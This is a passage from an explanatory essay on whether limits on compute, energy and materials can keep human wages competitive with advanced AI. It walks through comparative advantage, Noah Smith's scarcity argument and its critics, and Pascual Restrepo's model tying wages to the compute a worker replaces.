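# Can Energy and Materials Scarcity Keep Human Labor Competitive with Advanced AI?

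## How wages are set, and what it means for human labor to stay competitive

Economists who study the long-run effect of artificial intelligence on work often start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of paid work a person can, including physical work through machines. AI has moved quickly toward that point in office work. OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional seven hours on average. Tawil (2026) reports in *The AI Labor Debate* that expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. If an AI can do a job better than a person, why might anyone still hire the person?

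One reason human labor might stay competitive is that there may not be enough AI to do all the work. AI runs on chips, which need electricity, and the buildings that house them need land, minerals and often water for cooling. An employer who cannot get enough AI, or has more valuable uses for it, may hire a person for the remaining work. The economics needed to work out whether this keeps people employed, and at what pay, is mostly two centuries old.

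### What sets a wage

In a competitive market, pay settles at the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more unit of work. An employer gains by hiring as long as another hour of work adds more than it costs. Competition among employers pushes the wage up toward what that hour adds, but paying more than that would lose money. The marginal product depends on the surroundings as much as on the worker. A baker adds a lot of bread in a kitchen with idle ovens but very little in a crowded one.

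Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a textbook formula for this:

$$Y = A L^{a} K^{b}, \qquad w = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = a A L^{a-1} K^{b}$$

Here Y is output, L is labor, K is capital (factories, tools, roads), A is the level of technology and w is the wage. If, for example, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, doubling the number of workers without adding capital cuts the wage by about 24 percent. Doubling capital for the same number of workers raises the wage by about 32 percent, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. Better technology raises the wage in proportion. The formula also fixes the labor share, the part of national income that goes to wages, at a, which is 60 percent in this example. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave about the same long-run figure in a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell.

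AGI changes what belongs in L, because a machine that can do everything a worker does counts as another worker in the formula. Much of the disagreement about future wages is about how fast L then grows compared with K, A, and any input in fixed supply.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

A producer has an absolute advantage in something when it can make more of it than another producer can with the same time or resources. It has a comparative advantage when it can make the thing at a lower opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative it gives up. David Ricardo set out the distinction in 1817. A 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics site, illustrates it with a Lancashire weaving family that owns one loom. The master is twice as fast as the apprentice at everything, including winding bobbins. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because winding them would take the master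 away from the loom.

Numbers make it easier to see who ends up doing what. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a horse with a tractor. (A ton-mile is one ton moved one mile.)

| | Plowing, acres per day | Hauling, ton-miles per day | Opportunity cost of plowing one acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 5 | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 | 50 | 10 ton-miles |

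The tractor is better at both jobs, but the horse gives up less hauling for each acre it plows. Suppose a farmer owns one of each, has three acres to plow every day, and can sell any spare capacity as hauling. If the tractor does all the plowing, it needs three fifths of the day and has time left to haul 20 ton-miles. The horse can haul another 5, for a total of 25. If the horse instead plows one acre and the tractor plows two, the tractor has three fifths of its day left and hauls 30 ton-miles, so the farmer can sell more hauling when the horse plows.

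Ricardo's principle allows the tractor to do both jobs, though people often take it to mean that each side does only one. As Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won't be Missed*, only one side has to specialize. When one side is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

The horse frees a fifth of a tractor-day, enough for 10 ton-miles of hauling. At ten cents a ton-mile, that makes the horse worth a dollar a day to the farmer. If its feed, stabling and care cost $1.20 a day, the farmer does better without it, even though its comparative advantage in plowing hasn't changed.

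Something like this happened to England's working horses. Clark (2006), in *A Farewell to Alms*, puts their number at a peak of 3.25 million in 1901, long after the railways arrived, and at under 2 million by 1924. Clark writes that all of those horses could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage did not pay for their feed. The cost of feed alone doesn't explain the decline well, though, because the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread. In the discussion under the horse essay, its author leans toward the costs of shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, which tractors did not reduce. The author grants that this weakens the comparison with people, since AGI could cheapen far more of what a person needs than tractors did for horses.

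The farm example also assumes there is only one tractor. If the farmer can rent more at $4 a day, a fifth of a tractor-day costs 80 cents, and the horse is worth no more than that. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a model of how firms combine people with AI, shows more generally that a worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the cost of one machine. In one of its simulations, as the AI gets steadily more productive, people who are good at coordinating move into teams of AIs and keep their jobs, while people whose strength is production drop out of employment. Comparative advantage determines who ends up in each group throughout, and wages fall for both.

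Firms rarely work out opportunity costs. They look at prices, and the price of compute (the capacity of chips to perform calculations, counted in operations per second) reflects those costs. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to AI only if the compute plus the human time for checking and correcting costs no more than having a person do the task. Suppose a task takes a person an hour at $40, and checking the AI's version takes six minutes, or $4. The AI gets the task if the compute costs $36 or less. If the price of compute doubles, every such task whose compute bill was between $18 and $36 goes back to people. Compute prices do move with opportunity cost. Patel noted that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more in mid-2026 than three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. He attributed this to smarter models, which had raised the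 value of what the chip could be doing.

The farm example leaves out the fact that real jobs consist of steps that follow one another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that AI may end up doing a step on which the person holds the comparative advantage, however large that advantage is. When an AI does several steps in a row, a person can check the result once at the end. Handing a middle step back to the person breaks the run and adds another check, and the extra checking can outweigh the person's advantage. Working out comparative advantage task by task will therefore overstate how much work stays with people.

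Customers may also want a human. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for work where the person is part of what the customer is buying. This preference would be a reason to hire people even if AI were unlimited.

### Which inputs are scarce, and for whom

A shortage of any of its inputs can limit the supply of AI. AI needs some inputs that people do not, such as advanced chips, and a shortage of these is an AI-specific limit. Other inputs, such as energy and land, are shared resources, which both AI and people need. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, relies on this distinction in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. His case for continued human employment holds only if AI-specific limits are what constrain the supply of AI.

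Inputs also differ in whether investment can increase their total supply. Factories, power plants and chips are reproducible factors because investment can produce more of them, though often not quickly. An input whose total supply stays the same regardless of investment is called a fixed factor.

| Input | Who needs it | Can investment increase the supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | AI | Yes, but new chip factories take years |
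| Electricity | AI and people | Yes, over years, by building plants and power lines |
| Land | AI and people | No, though people can use it more intensively |
| Minerals | AI and people | Mines can expand over years; the stock in the ground is fixed |
| Water | AI and people | Partly: rainfall sets the local supply, and reuse or desalination adds to it at a cost |

Several of these entries depend on the time horizon. The supply of chips is nearly fixed this year but reproducible over ten years. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, expect compute to earn very high returns at first and then, once enough has accumulated, the same return as any other capital, although they allow that the adjustment "may last long". The order is reversed for electricity, which is reproducible over a decade because utilities can build power stations. Barnett, who considers a much longer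 run, groups energy with land among the inputs that investment cannot expand.

Law can also move an input from one class to the other. Electricity is a shared resource, but a government cap on how much data centers may draw would limit AI and leave the rest for everyone else. Without such a rule, a shared resource goes to whoever pays most for it. Smith's example is the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

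A fixed supply does not always mean a worsening shortage. Ricardo expected landowners to grow rich as population and incomes rose, but in England they mostly did not. Clark's explanation is that people spent little of their extra income on products that need land, farm yields rose, and coal replaced land as a source of energy. By the 1860s English coal was worth £66 million a year, compared with £114 million for all farm output.

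### Three meanings of "competitive"

The claim that human labor will stay competitive can mean three very different things. It can mean that some paid work for people will exist, that this work will pay more than the subsistence wage (just enough to keep a person alive), or that wages will rise along with the economy's output, so that labor's share of income does not fall. People arguing about AI and jobs often shift from one meaning to another.

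The claim that some work will exist is the easiest to defend and the least comforting. By 1821, Ricardo had built a model in which machines cause lasting unemployment, but it assumed that wages could not fall below a fixed subsistence level. Later economists saw that if firms can substitute labor for capital freely enough, every kind of labor has some positive marginal product, so there is some wage at which everyone could have a job. Clark calls this reassurance "of little practical value" because it leaves the wage entirely open. Barnett similarly argues that, even with AGI, someone willing to work for next to nothing can always find a job. In practice, even these jobs may not exist, since people cannot live on such pay and employers face costs beyond wages when they hire. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds no economic law that guarantees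 as many jobs as there are people who want them.

The earlier formula shows how the three need not move together. Suppose a and b remain 0.6 and 0.4, technology is unchanged, and AGI adds nine machine workers for every human one.

- If capital also grows tenfold, output grows tenfold and the human wage stays exactly where it was. Everyone can work and live as before, but the share of income going to human wages drops from 60 percent to 6.
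- If capital does not grow at all, output still roughly quadruples, while the wage falls by about 60 percent. A well-paid worker would still be far above subsistence. Someone who had been earning twice the subsistence wage would now be below it, with a job and in a much richer economy.

Neither case is a forecast. AGI would presumably also speed up factory construction and technological growth, both of which raise wages. In Restrepo's model, people still work and earn more on average than they did before AGI, but the labor share goes to zero because output grows so much faster than wages. Barnett stresses that someone whose wage is below subsistence could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

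Wages can also keep pace with output in the long run but rise too late to help a whole generation of workers. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) quotes three economic historians, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, who say that wages in the Industrial Revolution did eventually rise to reflect the new productivity, but that by many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime.

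The labor share is the easiest of these to track today. In the United States, the official measure divides what businesses pay for labor by the value of their output. It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000 and the lowest since records began in 1947. The index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series fell another 0.7 percent in the third quarter. Total pay can rise even as the labor share falls. If output grows by 3 percent in a year and the labor share shrinks by 1.6 percent, as it did in the year to that quarter, total pay grows by a little over 1 percent. The decline is also hard to attribute to AI. Haver Analytics, a data firm that adjusts the figures for taxes on production and imports, finds that the share fell from 69 to 61 percent between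 2000 and 2022, mostly before today's AI systems existed. It also finds that, as of early 2026, the further drop many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet".

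## The argument that a limit on AI alone keeps people in work

Noah Smith first argued in March 2024 that plentiful, well-paid jobs for people are possible even if AI becomes better than people at every task. Such jobs could last if a limit specific to AI holds back its supply. Most readers took him to be promising these jobs whatever happens, so he reposted the piece on Noahpinion in 2026 with a new introduction.

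He starts from Ricardo's principle but replaces the master weaver with a venture capitalist who types better than any secretary. The secretary has a job because there is only one venture capitalist, with only so many hours. AI doesn't have that limit, since anyone with the software can run another copy. But each copy needs compute, and the supply of compute at any moment is limited, however fast the world builds chips. Human brains and muscles don't need compute. Compute therefore goes to the most valuable uses of AI, and people do the rest of the work.

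### The doctor and the engineer

In Smith's example, an AI running on one unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. With one unit of compute and one human doctor available, having the AI see the patient produces $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn at something else, which Smith takes to be much less than $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200. The human gets the medical job, even though the AI is five times as productive at it, because a clinic that wanted the AI would have to outbid the engineering firm, paying $2,000 for an appointment worth $1,000.

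Smith thinks the pay could be good, too. If AI makes the economy grow by 10 or 20 percent a year, output per person could eventually reach $10 million, and people that rich would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Starting from the US level of about $86,000 in 2024, that would take 26 years at 20 percent growth and 50 years at 10 percent. A $300 haircut is perhaps ten times today's price, so hairdressers would be far better off than they are now, but they would fall well behind the rest of the economy because output per person would have grown more than a hundredfold. Smith worries about this sort of inequality, and imagines most people getting a small raise while a few owners of AI become quadrillionaires.

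But the haircut example leaves out the price of the AI alternative, which matters a great deal. Rich customers are often willing to pay much more than they have to. If a machine can give an equally good haircut for $5, a hairdresser can charge $300 only to people who specifically want a human.

### What happens when compute gets cheap

Many of Smith's readers objected that compute will become so cheap that his argument will no longer apply. Smith replies that they are confusing the cost of making AI with its opportunity cost. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. Using AI for its least valuable tasks then means giving up more. He thinks this holds however abundant AI becomes.

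He is right that the opportunity cost never reaches zero. But it can get very small, because it depends on the value of the last unit of compute, which falls as people run out of valuable things to do with it. A commenter on Noahpinion described a case where an AI costs one cent an hour to run and can earn $1,000 an hour trading stocks. Owners keep starting more copies, but the billionth can't also earn $1,000 an hour, because stock trading doesn't offer a trillion dollars an hour in profit. Once another trader would earn less than $100 an hour, the owners start running AI doctors instead, and they stop only when one more doctor would earn a cent an hour. A person could then compete by charging less than a cent an hour.

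Smith's own example can be extended the same way. Suppose there is now enough compute to do all the engineering worth paying for, and some is left over for medicine. Competition among AI providers pushes the price of an AI appointment down to the price of the compute it uses. The human doctor provides a fifth as much care in an hour, so patients will pay at most a fifth as much. (This assumes that they care only about the amount of care they get.)

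| Price of one unit of compute | Who sees patients | Human doctor's pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | People | $200 |
| $1,000 | People or AI | $200 |
| $500 | People and AI | $100 |
| $10 | People and AI | $2 |

The price of compute makes no difference to the doctor while it is above $1,000, but below that her pay falls in step with it. Her abilities, the AI's abilities and her comparative advantage do not change from one row to the next.

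She could look for a different job. If an AI does five times as much as a person in medicine but only twice as much in, say, bricklaying, she would earn $5 an hour as a bricklayer when compute costs $10. More generally, once there is enough AI to work alongside people in every job, the best wage a person can get is

$$w = \frac{p}{\min_j k_j}$$

where p is the price of the compute for an hour of AI work and k_j is how many times more an AI gets done in an hour than a person does in job j. Comparative advantage picks the job, the one where the AI's lead is smallest. The pay then depends on p and on the size of that lead. Restrepo derives a more general result of this kind from a growth model.

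A wage of two dollars an hour might buy more than it does today, because cheap compute would make many things cheap. The doctor's hourly wage would still buy a fifth of an AI appointment, as it did when compute cost $1,000. But the doctor could end up worse off, because food, housing and energy also need land and other resources, which may not get cheaper along with compute.

Even a temporary change in the price of compute could do lasting damage. Smith himself worries that AI could take over medicine and then, ten years later, become too valuable in other uses, so that medicine would need people again after the medical schools had withered.

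### Rock's law

Smith's optimistic case therefore depends on compute staying expensive. His main evidence that it might is Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have not risen much over the long run, so Smith infers that something else must be making the factories expensive. He adds that, unlike energy, these other inputs can't be diverted from households to make more chips.

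Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) traces the rule to Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, who credited it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that an advanced factory cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s and costs $10 to 20 billion or more now. That is a doubling about every five years, which roughly fits the rule. One of the newest machines for printing circuits onto chips costs over $400 million. Smith is surely right that cheap energy alone would not produce many of these machines.

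But the cost of a factory is a poor guide to the cost of compute, because each new generation of factories makes much more powerful chips. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) makes this point about transistors, whose unit cost fell while factories became more expensive. The same is true of AI chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Across all AI chips sold, a dollar has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. If the price of using compute fell at the same rate, compute that costs $1,000 to use today would cost $10 in under twelve years. The recent rise in H100 rents suggests that the price may not fall that smoothly, but high rents also give investors a reason to build more chips.

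In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, Steve Newman also argued that the world can presumably keep building factories even if each one costs more than the last. He added that if the next generation ever becomes too expensive to build, manufacturers can keep building the previous one. Smith replied only "Yep." When Newman asked whether it would make sense in the long run to invest heavily in turning energy into compute, Smith said he didn't know and that it depended on technology. Rock's law is good evidence that new compute takes time and a lot of money, but it gives little reason to expect a permanent shortage.

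### Having a job and being able to live on it

As with the horse on the farm, comparative advantage determines who does which task, but not what the work pays. Charles Dillon, who wrote *On comparative advantage and AGI*, argues in the discussion under economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok's post *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025) that comparative advantage alone "doesn't mean you get to eat." Dillon points out that about a billion people in Africa, 78 percent of the population, can't afford a healthy diet today, even though they all have a comparative advantage in something.

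In *What Will Remain for People to Do* (2025), the economist Daniel Susskind agrees that AGI would leave some tasks to people, because leaving people idle would be wasteful. But he finds no guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on. In his own earlier models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall to zero. Workers do better in a 2018 model by Acemoglu and Restrepo, but only if the economy keeps creating new tasks in which people have the comparative advantage.

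In Newman's version of the objection, a "planetary overlord" who cares only about output would have no reason to feed and house slow human workers, because the same land, materials and electricity could go into chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. Smith had used opportunity cost to explain why an employer would hire a person instead of an AI. Newman adds that employing the person also has an opportunity cost, because the resources that support the person could have gone into more AI.

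Smith replies that the ruler can't convert people's energy into AI if something else limits how much compute the world can make. He had conceded in the original post that, if more energy simply means more compute, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people can't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. He expects governments to prevent this, and he favors legal limits on data centers for that reason.

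By the end of the exchange, Smith and Newman agreed on nearly all of the economics, and their remaining disagreement was mostly about technology. Both thought that either a natural or a legal limit on AI would leave plenty of work for people. Without a limit, they agreed, society would have to share out the wealth another way, or a potentially large part of the population would become destitute. Smith added that such destitution would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. Newman did not expect any serious natural limit to appear.

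Smith concedes even more in a note at the end of his post, where he discusses Korinek and Suh's model. In that model, wages drop suddenly when machines take over the last task that only people could do. Smith describes this as a partial collapse, in which people lose most of the premium they earn for their skills but never become obsolete. Automation keeps raising wages in the model only when there are always some tasks AI can't do, which is not the situation his post set out to discuss. This is hard to reconcile with "high-paying" in the post's title unless compute stays scarce.

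### Tabarrok's replies

In January 2025, Tabarrok argued mostly from history. Over the last few centuries, population growth, cities and better transport have put the average worker in competition with millions of other people, many of them more capable, yet wages rose. The most capable workers can't teach at a university and stand on an assembly line at the same time, so they leave the assembly line to others. Tabarrok argued that AGI would also face limits and would specialize in the same way.

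He also noted that labor has received 50 to 60 percent of national income for at least 200 years, despite constant automation. He attributed the recent decline in labor's share in the US to employers shifting pay toward benefits such as health insurance. But the official figures already count those benefits as pay, so this shift cannot explain the decline in those figures.

Four weeks later, answering his critics in *What About the Horses*, Tabarrok now attributed the long rise in wages more to new technology and investment, which had outpaced growth in the number of workers, than to comparative advantage. On that account, it matters a great deal how quickly workers can be added. One commenter there observed that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

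Tabarrok's main new argument was that AI and people are not perfect substitutes. They would be only if AI were better than people by the same factor in every job. If an AI can replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, people can move into economics and free up AI for software. The economist Brian Albrecht likewise argues in *You are not a horse* that predictions of an all-AI economy depend on assuming perfect substitution. But the formula above still applies when AI's advantage varies between jobs. With Tabarrok's numbers, people become economists and earn half the price of an hour of AI work. That is much more than a thousandth, but it still falls when compute gets cheaper. Tabarrok grants that people could produce more but earn less, if the price of what they make falls faster than their output grows.

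Tabarrok has a stronger point about technology. AI should speed up invention and investment, and better tools would let each person produce more. But investors can choose between tools for people and full automation. *Learning more from horse employment history* includes a rough model of this choice in its comments section. In the model, if automation improves by 10 percent a year, human-operated technology has to improve by about 3.3 percent a year to keep wages level. If it improves at a more familiar 1 to 2 percent, wages fall by 2 to 3.5 percent a year. Tabarrok still hopes that people will own the AI and spend much of their new income on things other people make. He accepts that none of this guarantees higher wages.

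### When a slower worker gets in the way

A human worker may add nothing, although the argument so far has assumed that everyone adds at least a little. In the discussion on his blog Second Thoughts, Newman lists lower-quality work and the overhead of dealing with people among the holes in Smith's argument. Somebody has to explain the task to the human, wait for the result and fix the mistakes.

Suppose compute costs $10 a unit and an AI needs a fifth of a unit, or $2, to see a patient. If a human doctor sees the patient instead, an AI still has to brief her and check her decisions. If that takes a tenth of a unit, it costs $1, and the clinic could pay her up to $1. If it takes a quarter of a unit, it costs $2.50, and the clinic loses money by using her even if she works for free.

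Scarce compute makes this worse. At $2,000 a unit, the price at which she should be safest by Smith's argument, a tenth of a unit costs $200, the full value of her appointment. An employer could have people do the checking instead, but the $200 would have to cover their time too.

One of Newman's readers defended Smith on this point, arguing that the best AIs would be busy with fusion power and curing diseases, so customers would happily accept cheaper and worse human work. This seems reasonable for jobs that a person can finish alone, such as a haircut, which a customer can judge without asking an AI. It is much less convincing for an engineer on a team of AIs that all have to wait for her part of the design.

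After losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a person and a machine play as a team. For a while, people thought such teams beat machines playing alone, but Susskind writes that it is no longer clear that the human adds anything. People still make a living at chess because audiences like to watch people play, which would be true no matter how much compute was available.

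## A growth model in which wages equal the computing power a worker saves

Noah Smith's case for well-paid human work depends on compute staying scarce. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, assumes nearly the opposite. His paper *We Won't be Missed* models what people would earn if AGI existed and the world's compute kept growing without limit. Wages in the model do not fall to zero, and a worker's pay is tied to the value of the compute needed to replace that worker. In a podcast episode about the paper, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the paper as a formal version of the opportunity-cost argument.

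### Work done by people or by compute

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. For each kind,

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where X is the amount of work that gets done, L is the human labor that goes into it, Q is the compute, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labor. If matching one translator takes 50 units of compute, then 10 translators and 500 units of compute do the work of 20 translators. Better algorithms lower α, and more chips raise Q. AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work, so AI can do anything a person can if it gets enough compute. Whether the job is worth that much compute is a separate matter.

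The model also covers physical work, for which Restrepo lets Q stand for a bundle of compute and energy. Assuming that Q grows without limit therefore means assuming that the energy supply does too. For work that seems to need a human touch, he assumes that a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of compute can make up for the missing human. His example is an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour.

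In *Discussion*, their response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this works for athletes, because people value the human struggle in sport. In the slides *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo grants the point for both sport and art, but argues that even an art form everyone valued without limit would bring rising pay to only a few people.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

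Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work keeps increasing or its price rises without limit. His suggested examples are food, energy, science, logistics and national security. Work is supplementary if it can stay at the same level while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. His candidates include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and, possibly, academic economics.

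The definition of a bottleneck is broader than the word's usual meaning. String quartets would count as a bottleneck if people paid more and more for a concert as they got richer, with no upper limit, even though an economy could surely keep growing without one more quartet.

### Why AI doesn't leave the essential work to people

In the long run, AI does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that only people did one kind. The number of people is limited, so the amount of this work couldn't keep growing, but the rest of the economy would, because AI can do everything else and compute keeps expanding. The price of the human work would then rise without limit, by the definition of a bottleneck. The compute needed to do the same work has a finite cost, which doesn't rise as the economy adds compute. Eventually the work would be worth more than the compute, and employers would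 start giving some of it to AI.

Comparative advantage requires only one side to specialize, as with the horse and the tractor. AI can make both bread and wine while people make only wine. A small numerical example shows why people are the ones who specialize.

Suppose there are 100 people, each of whom can make one unit of bread or one unit of wine a day. AI needs one unit of compute to match a baker and four to match a winemaker, so people have a comparative advantage in wine. Output is the square root of the product of bread and wine, so each is of little use without the other. The last two columns assume that AI does whatever pays best.

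| Units of compute | Output if AI only bakes | Output if AI does what pays best | Daily wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 250,100 | 1 | 0.04% |

With up to 400 units of compute, leaving all the wine to people doesn't reduce output. With 10,000 units, leaving all the wine to people would give the economy a hundred times as much bread as wine, because 100 people can't make more than 100 units of wine. Using a little under half of the compute to make wine raises output from 1,000 to 2,600. All the people still make wine, as comparative advantage predicts, but they make only 100 of the 1,300 units.

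### What a worker earns

Once AI does some of every kind of work, a person who makes a unit of wine saves four units of compute. The economy can use those four units elsewhere, so having the person is exactly like having four more units of compute. The 100 winemakers are therefore equivalent to 400 units, and the economy behaves as if it had Q + 400 units in all. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Output is then proportional to this combined total:

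$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s C_s H_s\right), \qquad w_s = A\,C_s$$

Here H is the number of people with skill s, and C is their compute-equivalent, the compute needed to reproduce one such person's work. If a person can do several jobs, C is measured for the job that would take the most compute. A is the output from one more unit of compute, which is also the price of compute. (In Barnett's formula, A stood for technology.) In the bread-and-wine economy, A is a quarter and C is 4, which gives the wage of 1.

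Barnett's formula multiplies labor by capital, but Restrepo's model adds labor and compute in the long run. More compute therefore does not make a winemaker more productive, and the wage in the table stops rising.

The wage doesn't collapse either, whereas the pay of Smith's doctor fell in step with the price of compute. The difference is that Restrepo measures the price of compute in goods, and one more unit of compute always produces the same amount of extra output because nothing else in his economy ever runs short. In his economy, prices would fall along with the doctor's pay.

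How much people gain depends on how uneven AI's abilities are, so Tabarrok was right that it matters whether AI is better by the same factor at everything. In the example, the wage ends at 1, twice its original level, because wine takes AI four times as much compute as bread. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for both, A doubles, C halves and the wage stays at 1. But if they reduce the compute needed for wine alone, until it takes no more than bread, the wage drops to 0.5, its level before AI.

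People may be the only ones doing some kinds of supplementary work, but this doesn't raise their pay, because employers would replace them if they cost more than the compute needed to do so. Restrepo explains that such work isn't automated because so many people already do it that pay is too low to justify the compute. Fortune (2026) reported him as arguing that most human work won't be automated, but the paper only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be. People who keep these jobs have stable work without the prospect of rising pay.

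### The wage in dollars

An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), although the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the formula gives these wages:

| Compute-equivalent (operations per second) | H100s needed | Hourly wage | Pay for 2,000 hours |
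|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2.74 | $5,480 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | $27.40 | $54,800 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $274 | $548,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | $2,740 | $5.48 million |

In one place, Restrepo estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and in another, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. The tenfold difference in the lower bound does not affect his theorems, but it is large enough to separate a livable wage in the United States from deep poverty.

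Brain compute may also be the wrong measure, because wages in this model depend on how much compute an AI needs for the job, which can be far less than the brain uses. Multiplying two long numbers occupies a person's whole brain for a minute but takes a chip only a handful of operations. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, puts reasoning by language models at 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations. If that is a rate per second, even the top of the range implies a wage of under 3 cents an hour.

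Rents also change quickly. The H100 index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. A person whose compute-equivalent stayed the same would have lost 58 percent of their pay over that period. This fall is hard to reconcile with Patel's remark that an H100 cost more in mid-2026 than three years earlier, though rents on longer contracts did rise from late 2025. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a more recent, sudden glut. None of these rents is a good guide to Restrepo's long-run price, which depends on what a chip can produce once AI can do every job.

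### Labor's share of income

Total wages are at most A times everyone's combined compute-equivalent. Dividing by output cancels A and leaves a limit on the labor share:

$$\text{labor share} \le \frac{\sum_s C_s H_s}{Q + \sum_s C_s H_s}$$

The numerator stays the same while Q grows, so the share falls toward zero. If people do some supplementary work on their own, they earn less than their compute-equivalent, and the share is lower still.

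Suppose there are five billion workers, each equivalent to 10¹⁶ operations a second, for a total of 5 × 10²⁵. Bara puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 10²², so the limit is currently close to 100 percent, too high to rule anything out. If compute doubled every year, the limit would fall to 50 percent after about 12 years and 1 percent after about 19. Assuming 10¹⁸ operations per worker instead would multiply the wage by a hundred but delay both dates by less than seven years. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. The human share would then be far too small to measure.

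The paper's title comes from this result. If half of the people in the bread-and-wine economy stopped working, output would fall by half with no compute, but by only 0.02 percent with a million units of compute.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline in the labor share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In their model, automation raises wages until the labor share falls to a level that depends on capital per worker, after which further automation lowers wages.

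In Restrepo's basic model, wages level off while output keeps growing. In his extension to science, wages keep rising too, because AI also does research that improves technology across the whole economy. Wages and output are both multiplied by this rising level of technology. If compute grows by 20 percent a year, and ideas get harder to find so that technology grows half as fast as compute, wages rise by 10 percent a year and output by 30 percent. People would keep getting richer from their work alone, even though labor's share of income would still fall toward zero.

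### Gradual and sudden transitions

Restrepo compares two extreme routes to this long run. In one, the compute-binding transition, the algorithms are ready early, but employers must wait until there is enough compute to make them worth using. AI first takes over the jobs that need the least compute. While workers are leaving such a job, their pay falls gradually along with the price of compute. Once they have all moved to other work, their pay rises again until AI starts on the next job. Total wages rise throughout, assuming all work is a bottleneck and more compute in one part of the economy makes labor more valuable in the others.

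In the bread-and-wine table's simple case, AI takes over the baking as compute grows from 0 to 100 units, and the bakers gradually become winemakers. After that, bread becomes more plentiful and wine more valuable, so the wage rises from 0.5 to 1.

In an algorithm-binding transition, there is plenty of compute, and AI takes over a job as soon as someone works out how to automate it. Suppose there are 10,000 units of compute but AI can't yet make wine. The winemakers then earn 5 units a day, ten times the original wage, because they are the only people who can supply something everyone needs. When AI learns to make wine, their pay immediately falls to 1 unit a day. Output rises from 1,000 to 2,600, and compute owners' income rises from 500 to 2,500.

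Wages don't always fall when AI learns a new job, since the extra output can raise pay elsewhere. But they always fall when AI learns the last job a group of workers can do. Wages drop in a similar way in Korinek and Suh's model.

A shortage of compute therefore gives people time to change jobs, but it doesn't change the wage they end up with. Thompson and colleagues expect that in the real transition, automating some tasks will require more compute and automating others will require better algorithms. They also think the transition could be slow, citing an analysis of computer vision which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automating the work halved every year.

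### The no-AGI zone

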